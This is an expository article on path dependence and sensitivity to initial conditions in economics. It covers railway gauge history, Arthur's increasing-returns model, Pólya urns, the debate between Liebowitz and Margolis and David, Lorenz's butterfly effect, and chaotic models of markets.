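# Path Dependence and Sensitivity to Initial Conditions in Economic and Financial Systems

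## What it means for an economic outcome to depend on history

An economic process is path dependent when its long-run outcome depends on past events and not only on present conditions such as tastes, costs and technology. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a good example. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches (1.435 metres), and no other gauge has ever been as common. The economic historian Puffert traces it to horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle in England, where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. When Stephenson went on to build locomotive railways, he kept the gauge he was used to. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, but a railway gains from matching the lines it joins. Builders therefore nearly always copied neighbouring lines, and Stephenson's gauge spread.

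The standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from the coal tramways. Someone who knew everything about modern steel, freight and locomotives, but not this history, could not work out why the gauge has that width.

Sensitivity to initial conditions is distinct from path dependence and came into economics from mathematics and the study of weather. In some deterministic systems, a tiny difference in the starting state grows until two histories have nothing in common. People often confuse the two ideas with each other and with fragility, where a small shock can bring down a system. The differences matter for how far ahead anyone can forecast and whether anyone can trace an outcome to a cause.

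### Feedback, equilibrium and ergodicity

Negative feedback counteracts a change. When oil became expensive in the 1970s, people saved energy and companies explored for more oil, and by the early 1980s the price had dropped. This example comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, quoted on Quotewise. Positive feedback amplifies a change. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page gives the example of Facebook against Myspace, in which a network that gets ahead attracts more users, which puts it further ahead. Economists speak of increasing returns to adoption when a technology or a place becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Strong increasing returns can end in lock-in, where everyone keeps choosing the leading option, even those who would have preferred another if both were equally widely used.

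An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in once it gets there, because the forces on it balance. In another of Arthur's examples, Norway has a limited number of good sites for hydroelectric dams. As producers use them up, hydroelectricity becomes more expensive, and in equilibrium it shares the market with oil. An economist could calculate the shares from the costs, without knowing who built the first dam.

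With positive feedback there may be several equilibria, and costs and tastes may not determine which one occurs. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for the left or the right. At first they drive on both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers adopt it. A dog running into the road at the right moment might decide which side wins. Arthur observed that knowing the drivers' preferences would not help anyone predict the side. It would also be hard to identify the exact cause afterwards, and wrong to conclude that the winning side was better.

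Arthur calls a market outcome ergodic if two different sequences of small events lead, in all likelihood, to the same market shares in the long run. The Norwegian energy market is ergodic in this sense, but the island is not, because a small event such as a dog in the road could have led everyone to drive on the other side. The economic historian Paul David made the idea of path dependence widely known. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), he defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events can strongly influence the eventual outcome, including "happenings dominated by chance elements rather than systematic forces".

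### Outcomes, long-run equilibria and the order of events

"History matters" is a loose claim, and Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, broke it into several that researchers can test separately. Write *x*<sub>t</sub> for the outcome in period *t* and *h*<sub>t</sub> for the history up to that point. A rule *G*<sub>t</sub> turns the history into the next outcome:

*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *G*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>t</sub>)

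The rule may give a definite result or only a set of probabilities. Page calls a process outcome-dependent if the result in a given period depends on past outcomes or on the date. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on past outcomes. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not vice versa. Page illustrates the difference with the westward expansion of the United States. Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where settlers had gone in the previous three years. But people would probably have moved from Ohio to California eventually, even without the gold strike at Sutter's Mill.

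Two imaginary urns illustrate the difference precisely. Each starts with one maroon ball and one brown. In the Pólya process, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back together with another of the same colour. The share of maroon balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere, such as at 80% in one run and 63% in another. In what Page calls the Balancing Process, the added ball is of the opposite colour to the one drawn. If a large urn drifts to 60% maroon, most draws will be maroon, so most of the added balls will be brown and the share will fall back towards one half. The share therefore settles at one half in every run, even though each draw still depends on earlier draws.

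Showing that this year's outcome depended on last year's does not yet show anything about the long run. The reason is the Ergodic Theorem, which Page thinks historians neglect. Suppose that a process has a finite number of possible states, that the chances of moving between them stay the same over time, and that it can get from any state to any other, however improbable the route. Then it has only one long-run distribution of outcomes, which does not depend on early history. Anyone who claims that an event changed the long run has to show which of these conditions fails. This is hard because even improbable changes count as possible. A country could, for example, tear up all its railway track and relay it at another width. In practice, the time a process takes to reach its long-run distribution often matters more than the theorem. Page notes that a process with very many states may take so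 long to reach its equilibrium that the equilibrium is useless as a prediction. The same is true of a process whose only way out of a state is very unlikely.

Page's other distinction concerns order. In the Pólya urn, draw three maroon balls and then a brown, or a brown and then three maroon. Either way the urn holds four maroon balls and two brown, and the next draw is maroon with probability 2/3. The two sequences are even equally likely:

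1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20

Only the totals matter, not the order of the draws. Page calls this "phat dependence", an anagram of "path", and keeps "path dependence" for processes in which the order can matter. One example is an urn that starts with one maroon ball and one brown, where the number of balls added doubles each time, from one after the first draw to two after the second and four after the third. Drawing maroon then brown leaves two maroon balls and three brown, while drawing brown then maroon leaves three maroon and two brown. The totals drawn are the same, but the odds for the next draw are reversed. A statistical model that includes only the totals would miss this effect.

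The Pólya urn, the usual textbook example of path dependence, is not path dependent by this strict standard. Most economists follow David's wider usage, which covers both kinds. Page's distinction still matters when a historian's argument depends on the order of events.

Page also argues that positive feedback alone is not enough to make history matter. A century ago petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them, and electric cars at first outsold petrol ones. But drivers could carry petrol in a can, while most Americans lived outside the cities and the limited electrical supply was inside them. Page reckons that petrol would win almost every time if history were rerun a million times. Nobody can check that figure, because it is a judgement about the technologies, but the logic behind it is sound. An option that gains far more from each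 new adopter than its rivals do can overcome a poor start.

### Lorenz's rounded numbers

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came across sensitive dependence while testing a method of weather forecasting. In the 1950s some forecasters believed that linear formulas, which predict tomorrow's temperature in New York from a weighted sum of earlier readings there and elsewhere, could do as well as any other method. Lorenz doubted it. *The Essence of Chaos* (Lorenz, 1993) describes his plan to simulate a miniature atmosphere with known equations on a computer and see how well the linear formulas predicted its weather. He needed weather that never repeated itself, because anyone can forecast a repeating pattern by looking back one cycle. After many attempts he found a suitable system with twelve variables. A computer the size of a large desk took about a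 minute to simulate a day.

Lorenz wanted a closer look at one stretch of a computer weather simulation, so he restarted it using numbers from an earlier printout. An hour later, after two simulated months, the new weather looked nothing like the old. Lorenz suspected a faulty vacuum tube, but the two runs had agreed at first, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the one before it, with the gap doubling about every four simulated days. The rounding in the printout had caused the difference, since it showed three decimal places and the computer, as Emanuel (2011) reports in *Edward Norton Lorenz*, worked with six.

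Retellings differ on the details. Campbell (2025), in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon—but not how you think*, reports that .506127 became .506, while the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine reports that 0.785329 became 0.785. Emanuel and Campbell date the episode to 1961, but Lorenz remembered describing it at a meeting in Tokyo in 1960. The arithmetic still fits Lorenz's account. Cutting .506127 to .506 makes an error of about one part in 4,000. The error doubles every four days, so it grows by a factor of 4,096 in 48 days. That falls in the second month, when Lorenz saw the last resemblance disappear.

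A deterministic system is one whose present state fixes its future. Such a system shows sensitive dependence on initial conditions if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until the resulting paths no longer resemble each other. Chaos is bounded, irregular motion with this property.

Before the butterfly, Lorenz sometimes used a sea gull as the illustration, and Emanuel found a physicist writing in 1898 that a grasshopper in Montana might turn a storm away from Philadelphia. Philip Merilees chose the butterfly when he was convening a session at a scientific meeting in Washington and had to submit a title for Lorenz's talk without being able to reach him. In the talk, *Predictability* (1972), Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas, and left the question open. He thought the evidence that the atmosphere is unstable was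 "overwhelming", but was unsure whether such a small, local disturbance would spread in calm air or cross the equator. The physicist Tim Palmer adds in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that the talk was about errors passing from small eddies up to large storms, which Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963 cannot represent.

### Three things called the butterfly effect

In popular use, the phrase covers almost any story in which something small comes before something large. Campbell mentions a social media trend of people telling how a missed train led them to a future spouse. In writing about economies, the phrase usually means path dependence, sensitive dependence, or the amplification of a small shock by a fragile system.

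Path dependence works through chance. In one of Page's urn models, someone draws and replaces balls of two colours until three in a row match, then removes the other colour, so every later draw is the same. Two of these urns can start with identical contents and end up with opposite colours, whereas two chaotic systems that start identically have identical futures. Page therefore considers it a misunderstanding to equate early path dependence with sensitivity to initial conditions. Early outcomes change the odds of later ones without fixing them, as when judges give weight to precedent but sometimes overturn it.

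The line between chance and determinism is less firm than that suggests. Arthur defined "small events" as those outside the observer's knowledge, and held that someone with infinitely detailed information about drivers, dogs and traffic lights could have predicted which side of the road drivers would settle on. Path dependence and chaos still differ in when small differences matter. Lorenz pointed out that "initial" conditions can be those at the start of any period an investigator wants to study, and a chaotic system keeps magnifying small differences for as long as it runs. In the urn, nothing that happens after the third matching ball affects the outcome.

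Forecasts of a path-dependent process tend to be poor at first and good later. Before Stephenson's railways, nobody could have predicted which gauge would become the world's most common, but once networks existed, a forecaster who expected each new line to match its neighbours would seldom have been wrong. We can credit or blame a decisive event for an outcome when we know what the alternative was. Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert concludes that the later history of track would have been different, "perhaps far different", had they won. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if an event had gone differently, and the rival bid makes it fairly solid.

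In a chaotic system, only the near future can be predicted in detail. Better measurement extends the forecast slowly. If errors double every four days, a tenfold improvement in accuracy adds about thirteen days. Averages may be more predictable than details. Lorenz proposed that tiny disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur and at most change their sequence. In Page's terms, weather of that kind is outcome-dependent but not equilibrium-dependent, so the butterfly effect is a poor analogy for the history of railway gauges.

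The butterfly image is even less suited to assigning blame for an outcome. Lorenz argued that if one flap can cause a tornado, so can every other flap by every other butterfly, and that a flap can just as well prevent a tornado. No one can disturb the real atmosphere and also observe what it would have done undisturbed, so Lorenz compared pairs of computer runs. An economist who wants to make the same comparison needs a model that represents the real economy closely enough to substitute for it.

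A fragile system can amplify small disturbances without being chaotic. Lorenz gave a numerical test. Suppose a difference of one unit between two states grows to a hundred. If a difference of a hundredth of a unit grows only to one, the system multiplies disturbances by a fixed factor and is not chaotic. In a chaotic system, even a difference of a millionth of a unit eventually grows to a hundred. The old rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail describes instability without chaos. According to the mathematician Bo-Wen Shen, whom Campbell interviewed, Lorenz saw it that way too. Shen adds that no later small event in the rhyme reverses the loss.

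In a financial cascade, one failure causes the next. A bank with little capital may fail because of a single bad loan and cause the banks that lent to it to fail too, while a well-capitalised bank would absorb the same loss. The bad loan is the trigger, and the thin capital and the debts between banks are the vulnerability. A forecaster can rarely predict the trigger or its date, but can sometimes measure the vulnerability beforehand and estimate how large a loss the system could bear. The loan caused the collapse, but if any of many other loans would have done the same a month later, preventing that one would have changed little except the date. An investigator therefore needs a record of the day's events to identify the trigger, and balance sheets from the months before to judge the vulnerability.

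## Models of positive feedback and lock-in

Stephenson's gauge spread because each new railway gained by matching the lines it joined. Such positive feedback makes the outcome hard to predict, as the English economist Alfred Marshall found when he considered, in his *Principles*, several firms whose costs fall as they grow. He showed that one firm would eventually take the whole industry, but he could not say which, because the winner would be, as Arthur quotes him, "whichever firm first gets a good start".

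Arthur solved this problem in his 1983 paper by making the start part of the model. According to the Santa Fe Institute, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the Economic Journal published a version of it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In his foreword to Arthur's book, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1994) highlighted the role of chance in the models and the fact that "the object of study is a history".

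### Two technologies and a queue of buyers

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Each buyer keeps an old machine until it wears out, then has to choose A or B at once and stays with that choice. There are two types of buyer in equal numbers. R-types naturally prefer A and S-types naturally prefer B. Both types also get more from a technology the more people have already chosen it, because makers improve a technology as they learn from its use. If *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> people have adopted each technology so far, the next buyer's payoffs are:

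| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | *a*<sub>R</sub> + *r* *n*<sub>A</sub> | *b*<sub>R</sub> + *r* *n*<sub>B</sub> |
| S-type | *a*<sub>S</sub> + *s* *n*<sub>A</sub> | *b*<sub>S</sub> + *s* *n*<sub>B</sub> |

Here *a*<sub>R</sub> is larger than *b*<sub>R</sub>, and *b*<sub>S</sub> is larger than *a*<sub>S</sub>. The numbers *r* and *s* measure the feedback and are positive when returns to adoption increase.

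Arthur simplified the model with several assumptions. Buyers cannot wait for a technology to improve. Later improvements do not reach machines already bought, so buyers have no reason to guess what others will do. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers. An outside observer knows all the payoffs but not when each old machine will wear out, and sees the next buyer as equally likely to be an R-type or an S-type.

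Puffert gives a version with numbers. An R-type gets 10 from A and 8 from B when nobody has adopted either, an S-type gets the reverse, and every earlier adoption adds 0.1. At first all buyers follow their natural preference, so A's lead over B goes up by one when an R-type arrives and down by one when an S-type arrives. An S-type deserts B once

8 + 0.1 *n*<sub>A</sub> > 10 + 0.1 *n*<sub>B</sub>

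which means once A leads by more than 20. At a lead of 21, both types choose A, the lead grows with every purchase, and no S-type ever chooses B again. If B gets 21 ahead, the same happens in its favour.

A's lead is therefore a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by chance at each step, and it has an absorbing barrier on each side. Once the walk touches a barrier, it never comes back. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* points out that this is the old problem of gambler's ruin, in which two players bet on coin tosses until one of them has no money left. In a fair game, the chance of winning from any position is the average of the chances from the two neighbouring positions. It must therefore rise in a straight line, from 0 when A is 21 behind to 1 when A is 21 ahead. If A leads by *x*, its chance of taking the market is

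(*x* + 21) / 42

A has a one-half chance of locking in from a tie, and lock-in takes 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions on average. If A leads by 7, its chance is 28/42, or two thirds.

Each adoption up to lock-in changes A's chance of winning by 1/42, whether the buyer is the first or the four-hundredth. Even the buyer who extends A's lead from 20 to 21 only raises that chance from 41/42 to 1. Had any one buyer been of the other type, A's chance after that purchase would have differed by 2/42, or about 5 percentage points. The outcome therefore depends entirely on the sequence of arrivals, but even a complete list of the buyers would not reveal a single one who decided it.

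Halving the feedback to 0.05 per adoption moves the barriers out to 41. Lock-in from a tie then takes 1,681 adoptions on average, nearly four times as many as before. A lead of 7 gives A a 59% chance of winning the market, down from 67%, and each adoption changes that chance by only 1/82. A small market may never lock in. Even with the original feedback, there is only about a 7% chance that either technology gets 21 ahead within the first hundred adoptions.

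A small departure from an even split between the two types can make one technology much more likely to win. If 51% of buyers are R-types, the gambler's ruin formula gives A a 70% chance of winning from a tie. If 55% are, the chance is 98.5%. Weaker feedback also makes the more popular technology more likely to win, because the contest lasts longer and luck has more time to average out. With 51% R-types and the feedback halved, A's chance rises from 70% to 84%. The winner is therefore hard to predict mainly when the rivals are closely matched or the feedback is strong. Arthur's warning against assuming that the winner was better is sound in a close contest, but in a lopsided one that assumption is usually right.

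### What changes when returns do not increase

Under constant returns, *r* and *s* are zero, so R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. A's lead still wanders, but there are no barriers, and the typical size of the lead grows only with the square root of the number of buyers, so both shares approach one half. After 10,000 adoptions, the typical lead is about 100, which gives the leader a share of about 50.5%.

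Under diminishing returns, each adoption makes a technology less attractive, as with hydroelectricity in Norway. If payoffs fall by 0.1 per adoption instead of rising, even R-types prefer B once A leads by more than 20, and the lead shrinks. The barriers reflect the walk instead of absorbing it, so the lead can never exceed 21. After 10,000 adoptions, each technology's share is within about a tenth of a percentage point of 50%.

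Arthur used four properties to compare these regimes, and defined each of them exactly:

- The outcome is efficient if, at every stage, none of the versions that buyers have adopted pays either type less than the versions they passed over.
- It is flexible if an arbitrarily small change in one technology's payoffs, made at any time, will alter some later buyer's choice.
- It is predictable if the observer can write down a forecast of the market shares beforehand that gets ever closer to the truth.
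- It is ergodic if the order of arrival makes no difference to the long-run shares.

| Returns to adoption | A's lead | A's long-run share | Efficient | Flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Free random walk | One half | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Reflecting barriers | One half | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | Absorbing barriers | 0 or 1 | Not necessarily | No | No | No |

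With increasing returns, an observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market and can calculate each one's odds, but cannot predict which one will win. The market also becomes more inflexible over time. When A leads by 121, an S-type buyer gets 10.1 more from A than from B, and an R-type buyer gets 14.1 more. A subsidy of 5 for B would not change any buyer's choice, while a subsidy of 15 would send every new buyer to B. Arthur described a government as standing on a "razor-edge" when it subsidises the weaker of road and rail to keep the two in balance, because a small subsidy has no effect and a large one drives out the option that was ahead.

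Lock-in survives many changes to the model, such as adding more technologies or making one type of buyer more numerous. But Arthur found that the two technologies can share the market if the feedback is limited, as when makers eventually learn all there is to learn and the payoffs level off. A historian who argues for lock-in therefore has to show that the advantage of being ahead kept growing long enough to outweigh people's differing needs. This did not happen in cotton spinning, where ring frames and mules shared the market until the 1920s because mules, though less efficient, could spin a wider range of cotton and manufacturers had access to different grades.

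### Urns and the limits of increasing returns

The Pólya urn also has positive feedback, because each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn, but it does not drive out the minority colour. Suppose the urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown. Three maroon draws and one brown can occur in four orders, each with probability 1/20, so the chance of that total is 1/5. The other four possible totals after four draws are equally likely. The possible totals are equally likely after any number of draws, so a final share of 10% maroon is as likely as 50% or 90%.

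Early draws from the urn affect the final share of maroon balls more than later draws do, whereas every purchase before lock-in counts equally in Arthur's model. The first draw changes the expected final share from one half to either two thirds or one third. When the urn holds a thousand balls, a draw changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The urn does not lock in to one colour because its feedback is exactly proportional, so a colour with 60% of the balls has a 60% chance of gaining the next one. Arrow drew attention to nonlinear Pólya processes, in which the chance can differ from the share. Suppose someone draws three balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and then adds a ball of whichever colour came up more often. If maroon has 60% of the balls, it has a 64.8% chance of gaining the next one, so its share tends to rise further. An even split is now unstable,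 and the urn drifts towards a single colour. Which model fits a real market depends on whether a leader attracts more than its proportionate share of new customers.

Page used urn models to prove that neither increasing returns nor path dependence implies the other, although many writers treat them as the same thing. In these models, increasing returns mean that drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw.

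To show that path dependence does not require increasing returns, Page started with an urn holding one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown add each other in the same way. Drawing any colour therefore makes it less likely on the next draw. But if red balls are counted as maroon and green balls as brown, the process is a Pólya urn, in which the long-run share of maroon can take any value. A simpler example is an urn with ten maroon balls and ten brown. Someone draws and discards nineteen balls, then draws the last one repeatedly, putting it back each time. The first nineteen draws determine the last ball's colour, even though each draw of a colour reduced that colour's chances.

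To show that increasing returns are not enough for path dependence, Page started with an urn holding one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour. Drawing brown adds two brown balls in the first period, four in the second, and more in each later period. Both colours have increasing returns, since maroon is scarcer and adding one of each raises its share. But someone eventually draws a brown ball, after which brown pulls away, and every run ends with an urn that is almost entirely brown. Strong feedback on one side has a stronger version of the effect that the 55% majority of R-types has in Arthur's model.

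Page thinks order usually matters because one choice gets in the way of another. Suppose, for example, that a government considers projects one at a time and cannot undo an approval but can return to a rejected project. Three projects each lose 5 on their own, but each pair adds a benefit of 6 if both go ahead. The government rejects the first project and then the second. When the third comes up, the three pairs would together add 18 against losses of 15, a net gain of 3, so the government approves all three, and it would do so whatever order they came in. Page proved that if projects only help each other, a rule exists that gives the best result at every stage regardless of order. In Arthur's model, by contrast, a buyer who takes A cannot also take B, and nobody can go back and reconsider the early choices for the market as a whole.

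### A restaurant with two stable states

Buyers in Arthur's model never change their minds. Diners do, and the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, uses a restaurant to show that positive feedback can still leave a lasting mark. People like a busy restaurant. Let φ be the fraction of places filled, *p* the price, *h* what a given person would pay to eat there alone, and *J* the extra value of a full house. A person goes if *h* is greater than *p* − *J*φ, so attendance has to satisfy

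φ = P[*h* > *p* − *J*φ]

where P is the fraction of people for whom the inequality holds. Attendance appears on both sides, because it depends on itself.

Suppose that the amounts people would pay to eat in an empty restaurant are spread evenly from 0 to 20 euros. If a full house adds only 10 euros of value for each guest, each price has exactly one level of attendance. At 15 euros the restaurant is half full, whatever its past attendance. If a full house adds 30 euros of value, a price of 25 euros allows two stable states. An empty restaurant stays empty because nobody would pay 25 euros to eat there alone. A full one stays full because even the least interested person gets 30 euros of value from the company. A half-full restaurant is also in balance, but the balance is unstable, since one more guest starts it filling up and one fewer starts it emptying.

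If the owner of a full restaurant raises the price from 25 to 31 euros, the least interested 5% of guests stop coming. This makes the room a little less lively, so more people stop coming, and this continues until nobody is left. The restaurant stays empty even if the owner goes back to 25 euros. The price has to fall below 20 euros before the first guests return and attract the others. This is hysteresis, in which an effect remains after its cause is gone.

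As long as the price stays between 20 and 30 euros, a forecaster can predict attendance well from the price and the present attendance, but not from the price alone. The cause is also much easier to identify than in Arthur's queue, because a single price rise emptied the restaurant, which would otherwise have stayed full. Bouchaud describes models of this sort as plausible scenarios and says there is "no smoking gun" for them in the data. The restaurant example shows that hysteresis can arise without unusual behaviour, but not how many real markets have feedback strong enough to produce it.

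### Whether markets settle on the worse option

In the example with payoffs of 10 and 8, neither technology is better overall, since half the buyers like each. Lock-in is even useful there. Over a hundred buyers, a single technology yields 13.95 each on average, and an even split yields 12.45. To show that increasing returns could also do harm, Arthur used a second set of payoffs, in which all buyers are alike:

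| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first buyer takes A because its payoff is 10, compared with 4 for B. That makes A still more attractive to the second buyer. Each later buyer also takes A, and nobody adopts B. If each figure applies to the next ten buyers, a hundred buyers get a total of 1,450 from A, when they would have got 1,750 from B.

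This outcome is inefficient but not path dependent, because the buyers are identical and any order of arrival gives the same result. The first example is path dependent but not inefficient, since neither possible winner is worse than the other. David concluded in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, and Arthur's two tables support this conclusion.

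In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis used the second table to argue that real markets would rarely make this mistake. With some goods, such as technical standards, everyone's payoff depends on how many people eventually adopt. If all buyers know the table and expect a large market, they can all choose B from the start, and nobody will regret it. But foresight alone does not guarantee this outcome. If each buyer expects all the others to choose A, then A is the sensible choice, since a lone user of B gets only 4. Arthur pointed out in his 1989 article that rational expectations about later buyers can even make lock-in worse.

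Ownership is a better answer to the problem. Liebowitz and Margolis compare the technologies to two towns in which firms profit from having neighbours. Whoever owns the land in the better town can offer the first arrivals cheap leases and recover the money from later ones. The table shows how cheap this could be. An owner of B would have to pay the first ten buyers a little over 6 each and the next ten a little over 3, with a token amount for the ten after that. For an outlay of not much more than 90, B would become the better choice for every later buyer. The remaining seventy would gain up to 840 between them compared with an unused A, and the owner could charge them for part of it. If A has an owner too, B's owner can still outbid A's, because B creates more value in total. (Liebowitz and Margolis put B's total at 2,090, which does not follow from the table, but their argument needs only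 that it be the larger.)

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim may do so for life. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when they made it. In the third degree, people end up with the worse option even though someone knew of a better one and there was a feasible way to reach it. They argued that only the third degree conflicts with standard economics, and that it should be rare because anyone who knows of a large avoidable loss can make money by preventing it.

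David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objected that the three degrees classify outcomes by their efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. He also rejected Liebowitz and Margolis's use of the term lock-in. They reserve it for cases in which everyone would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of organising it. David agreed that such cases would be "as scarce as hens' teeth", and thought this made the definition useless. For David and Arthur, a system locks in when it enters the range of states from which it moves towards one particular equilibrium, whether good, bad or indifferent, as Arthur's market does at a lead of 21.

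David's more substantial point is that an earlier decision may have created the costs of switching. Suppose that moving everyone from A to B today would bring benefits of 300 and cost 350. Staying with A is then the efficient choice, and there is nothing to remedy. But an adviser would still want to know whether people could have avoided the need to spend the 350. David added that the obstacles change over time. Early on, many of the people who will be affected are not yet customers or do not know that they have a common interest. Later they know it, but have to organise a move together.

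Whether anyone could have avoided the mistake depends on what they could foresee. Puffert quotes Arrow's foreword as saying that Arthur's approach applies where "expectations are based on limited information". Puffert points out that in the second table, both buyers and suppliers may believe A will remain better, because they have only seen it being better. An owner of B who shares this belief will not spend 90 to promote B. David made a similar point about the pioneers of several technologies, including the makers of the first successful typewriters. These pioneers acted deliberately and for profit, but did not foresee the larger systems others would build around their choices.

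Much of this dispute is about terminology. If nobody could have known that B would become better, Liebowitz and Margolis call the result second-degree path dependence and deny that it is inefficient in any meaningful sense. David and Puffert call it lock-in to an inferior technology. Both sides expect the market to choose A. They disagree about the facts only when somebody did know that B would become better, and in that case ownership of B matters a great deal. If anyone may make B, a rival can wait until the first thirty buyers have adopted it and then sell it without having paid any of the 90. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this free riding may be important, but reply that patents and copyright often provide the missing owner. They also concede that theory can show only that harmful lock-in is possible, so evidence must decide how often it happens.

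Critics feared that belief in path dependence would encourage governments to pick winners. David instead advised keeping options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and spending money on finding out more before the market settles on one technology. An official at the start of Arthur's second table knows no more than the buyers do, and would probably pick A as well. Waiting delays the benefits of a common technology, so it is worthwhile only while there is still something to learn. In this table, B does not draw level with A until each has had thirty users.

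## Models of chaos in markets and business cycles

Unlike the market in Arthur's model, a chaotic market would never lock in. The faster small differences grew, the less far ahead anyone could forecast it.

The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby paths separate. If the motion stays within bounds, a positive exponent marks chaos. With an exponent of λ, an initial error δ grows after a time *t* to about δe<sup>λ*t*</sup>. Suppose that a forecaster can tolerate an error of ε. The forecast is good until δe<sup>λ*T*</sup> = ε, and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

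*T* = ln(ε/δ) / λ

The initial error sits inside a logarithm, which is why better measurement extends a forecast so slowly. The logistic map, which replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*) at each step, makes this concrete. Here are two runs that start one millionth apart:

| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.300000 | 0.0879 | 0.0434 | 0.1770 | 0.9418 |
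| Second run | 0.300001 | 0.0879 | 0.0430 | 0.1505 | 0.0331 |
| Gap | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | 0.026 | 0.91 |

To see why, write *x* as sin²θ. Then 4*x*(1 − *x*) equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. The exponent is therefore ln 2. An error of one millionth fills the whole range in about 20 steps, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately adds only 10 more steps. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about 3.3 steps for each extra decimal digit. It also proved that an exact formula for the value after *n* steps does not help, because the formula multiplies the rounding error in the angle by 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

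The exponent is an average. An error made when *x* is 0.45 shrinks to 0.4 times its size at the next step, while one made at 0.95 grows to 3.6 times its size. Some moments are therefore much better than others for making a forecast.

### A horizon that better measurement cannot extend

In the logistic map, and in Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963, a forecaster can still reach any date by making the initial error small enough. Lorenz proposed in 1969 that flows with many scales of motion are worse than this. Palmer explains the argument with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes brings smaller eddies into the model, but errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. If they grow twice as fast, the finer model gains three and a half days instead of another seven. The next halving gains half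 as much again, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

No improvement in measurement would extend the forecast beyond two weeks. Palmer noted that, as of 2024, nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have this property.

Palmer thinks the study of predictability matters for social science too, but gives no economic counterpart of Lorenz's result. The standard chaotic models of economies don't provide one either. They have only a few variables, linked by continuous equations, so a smaller initial error always allows a longer forecast. A counterpart would require errors about single purchases to grow faster than errors about firms, and errors about firms to grow faster than errors about whole industries. That may well be true, but an economy has a smallest scale, the single transaction, whereas Lorenz's sum requires ever smaller scales.

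### Overshooting in production, tastes and growth

The economist Richard Day came to chaos through simulations of industries. In a model of pig farming built in 1968 with West German data, investment in buildings seemed to settle into a five-period cycle, roughly repeated it three times, and then wandered off. Day (1982), in *Dynamical Systems Theory and Complicated Economic Behavior*, reduced such models to a simple mechanism. Producers pay for this year's output out of last year's revenue. Revenue rises with output at first, but once the market is well supplied, selling more pushes the price down so far that revenue falls. This hump in the revenue curve is the nonlinearity that produces chaos. If demand is a straight line, then in suitable units

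*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *m* *x*<sub>t</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>t</sub>)

where *x* is output and *m* is the highest price any buyer would pay, divided by the cost of making one unit. For *m* between 1 and 3, output settles down. Above 3 it alternates between a high and a low level, and above about 3.45 it repeats every four periods. Further doublings follow at ever shorter intervals until chaos begins at about 3.57. At 4 the equation is the logistic map in the table.

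The feedback here is negative, since a glut this year means less production next year, but it acts late and strongly enough to overshoot.

The demand that chaos requires is plausible. At the level of output where price equals cost, an *m* of 3.57 means that a 10% rise in price cuts purchases by about 4%, which is believable for a staple food. The producers' behaviour is less plausible. When *m* is 4, they sometimes produce so much that the price falls almost to zero, yet they never store goods, save cash or learn from the last glut.

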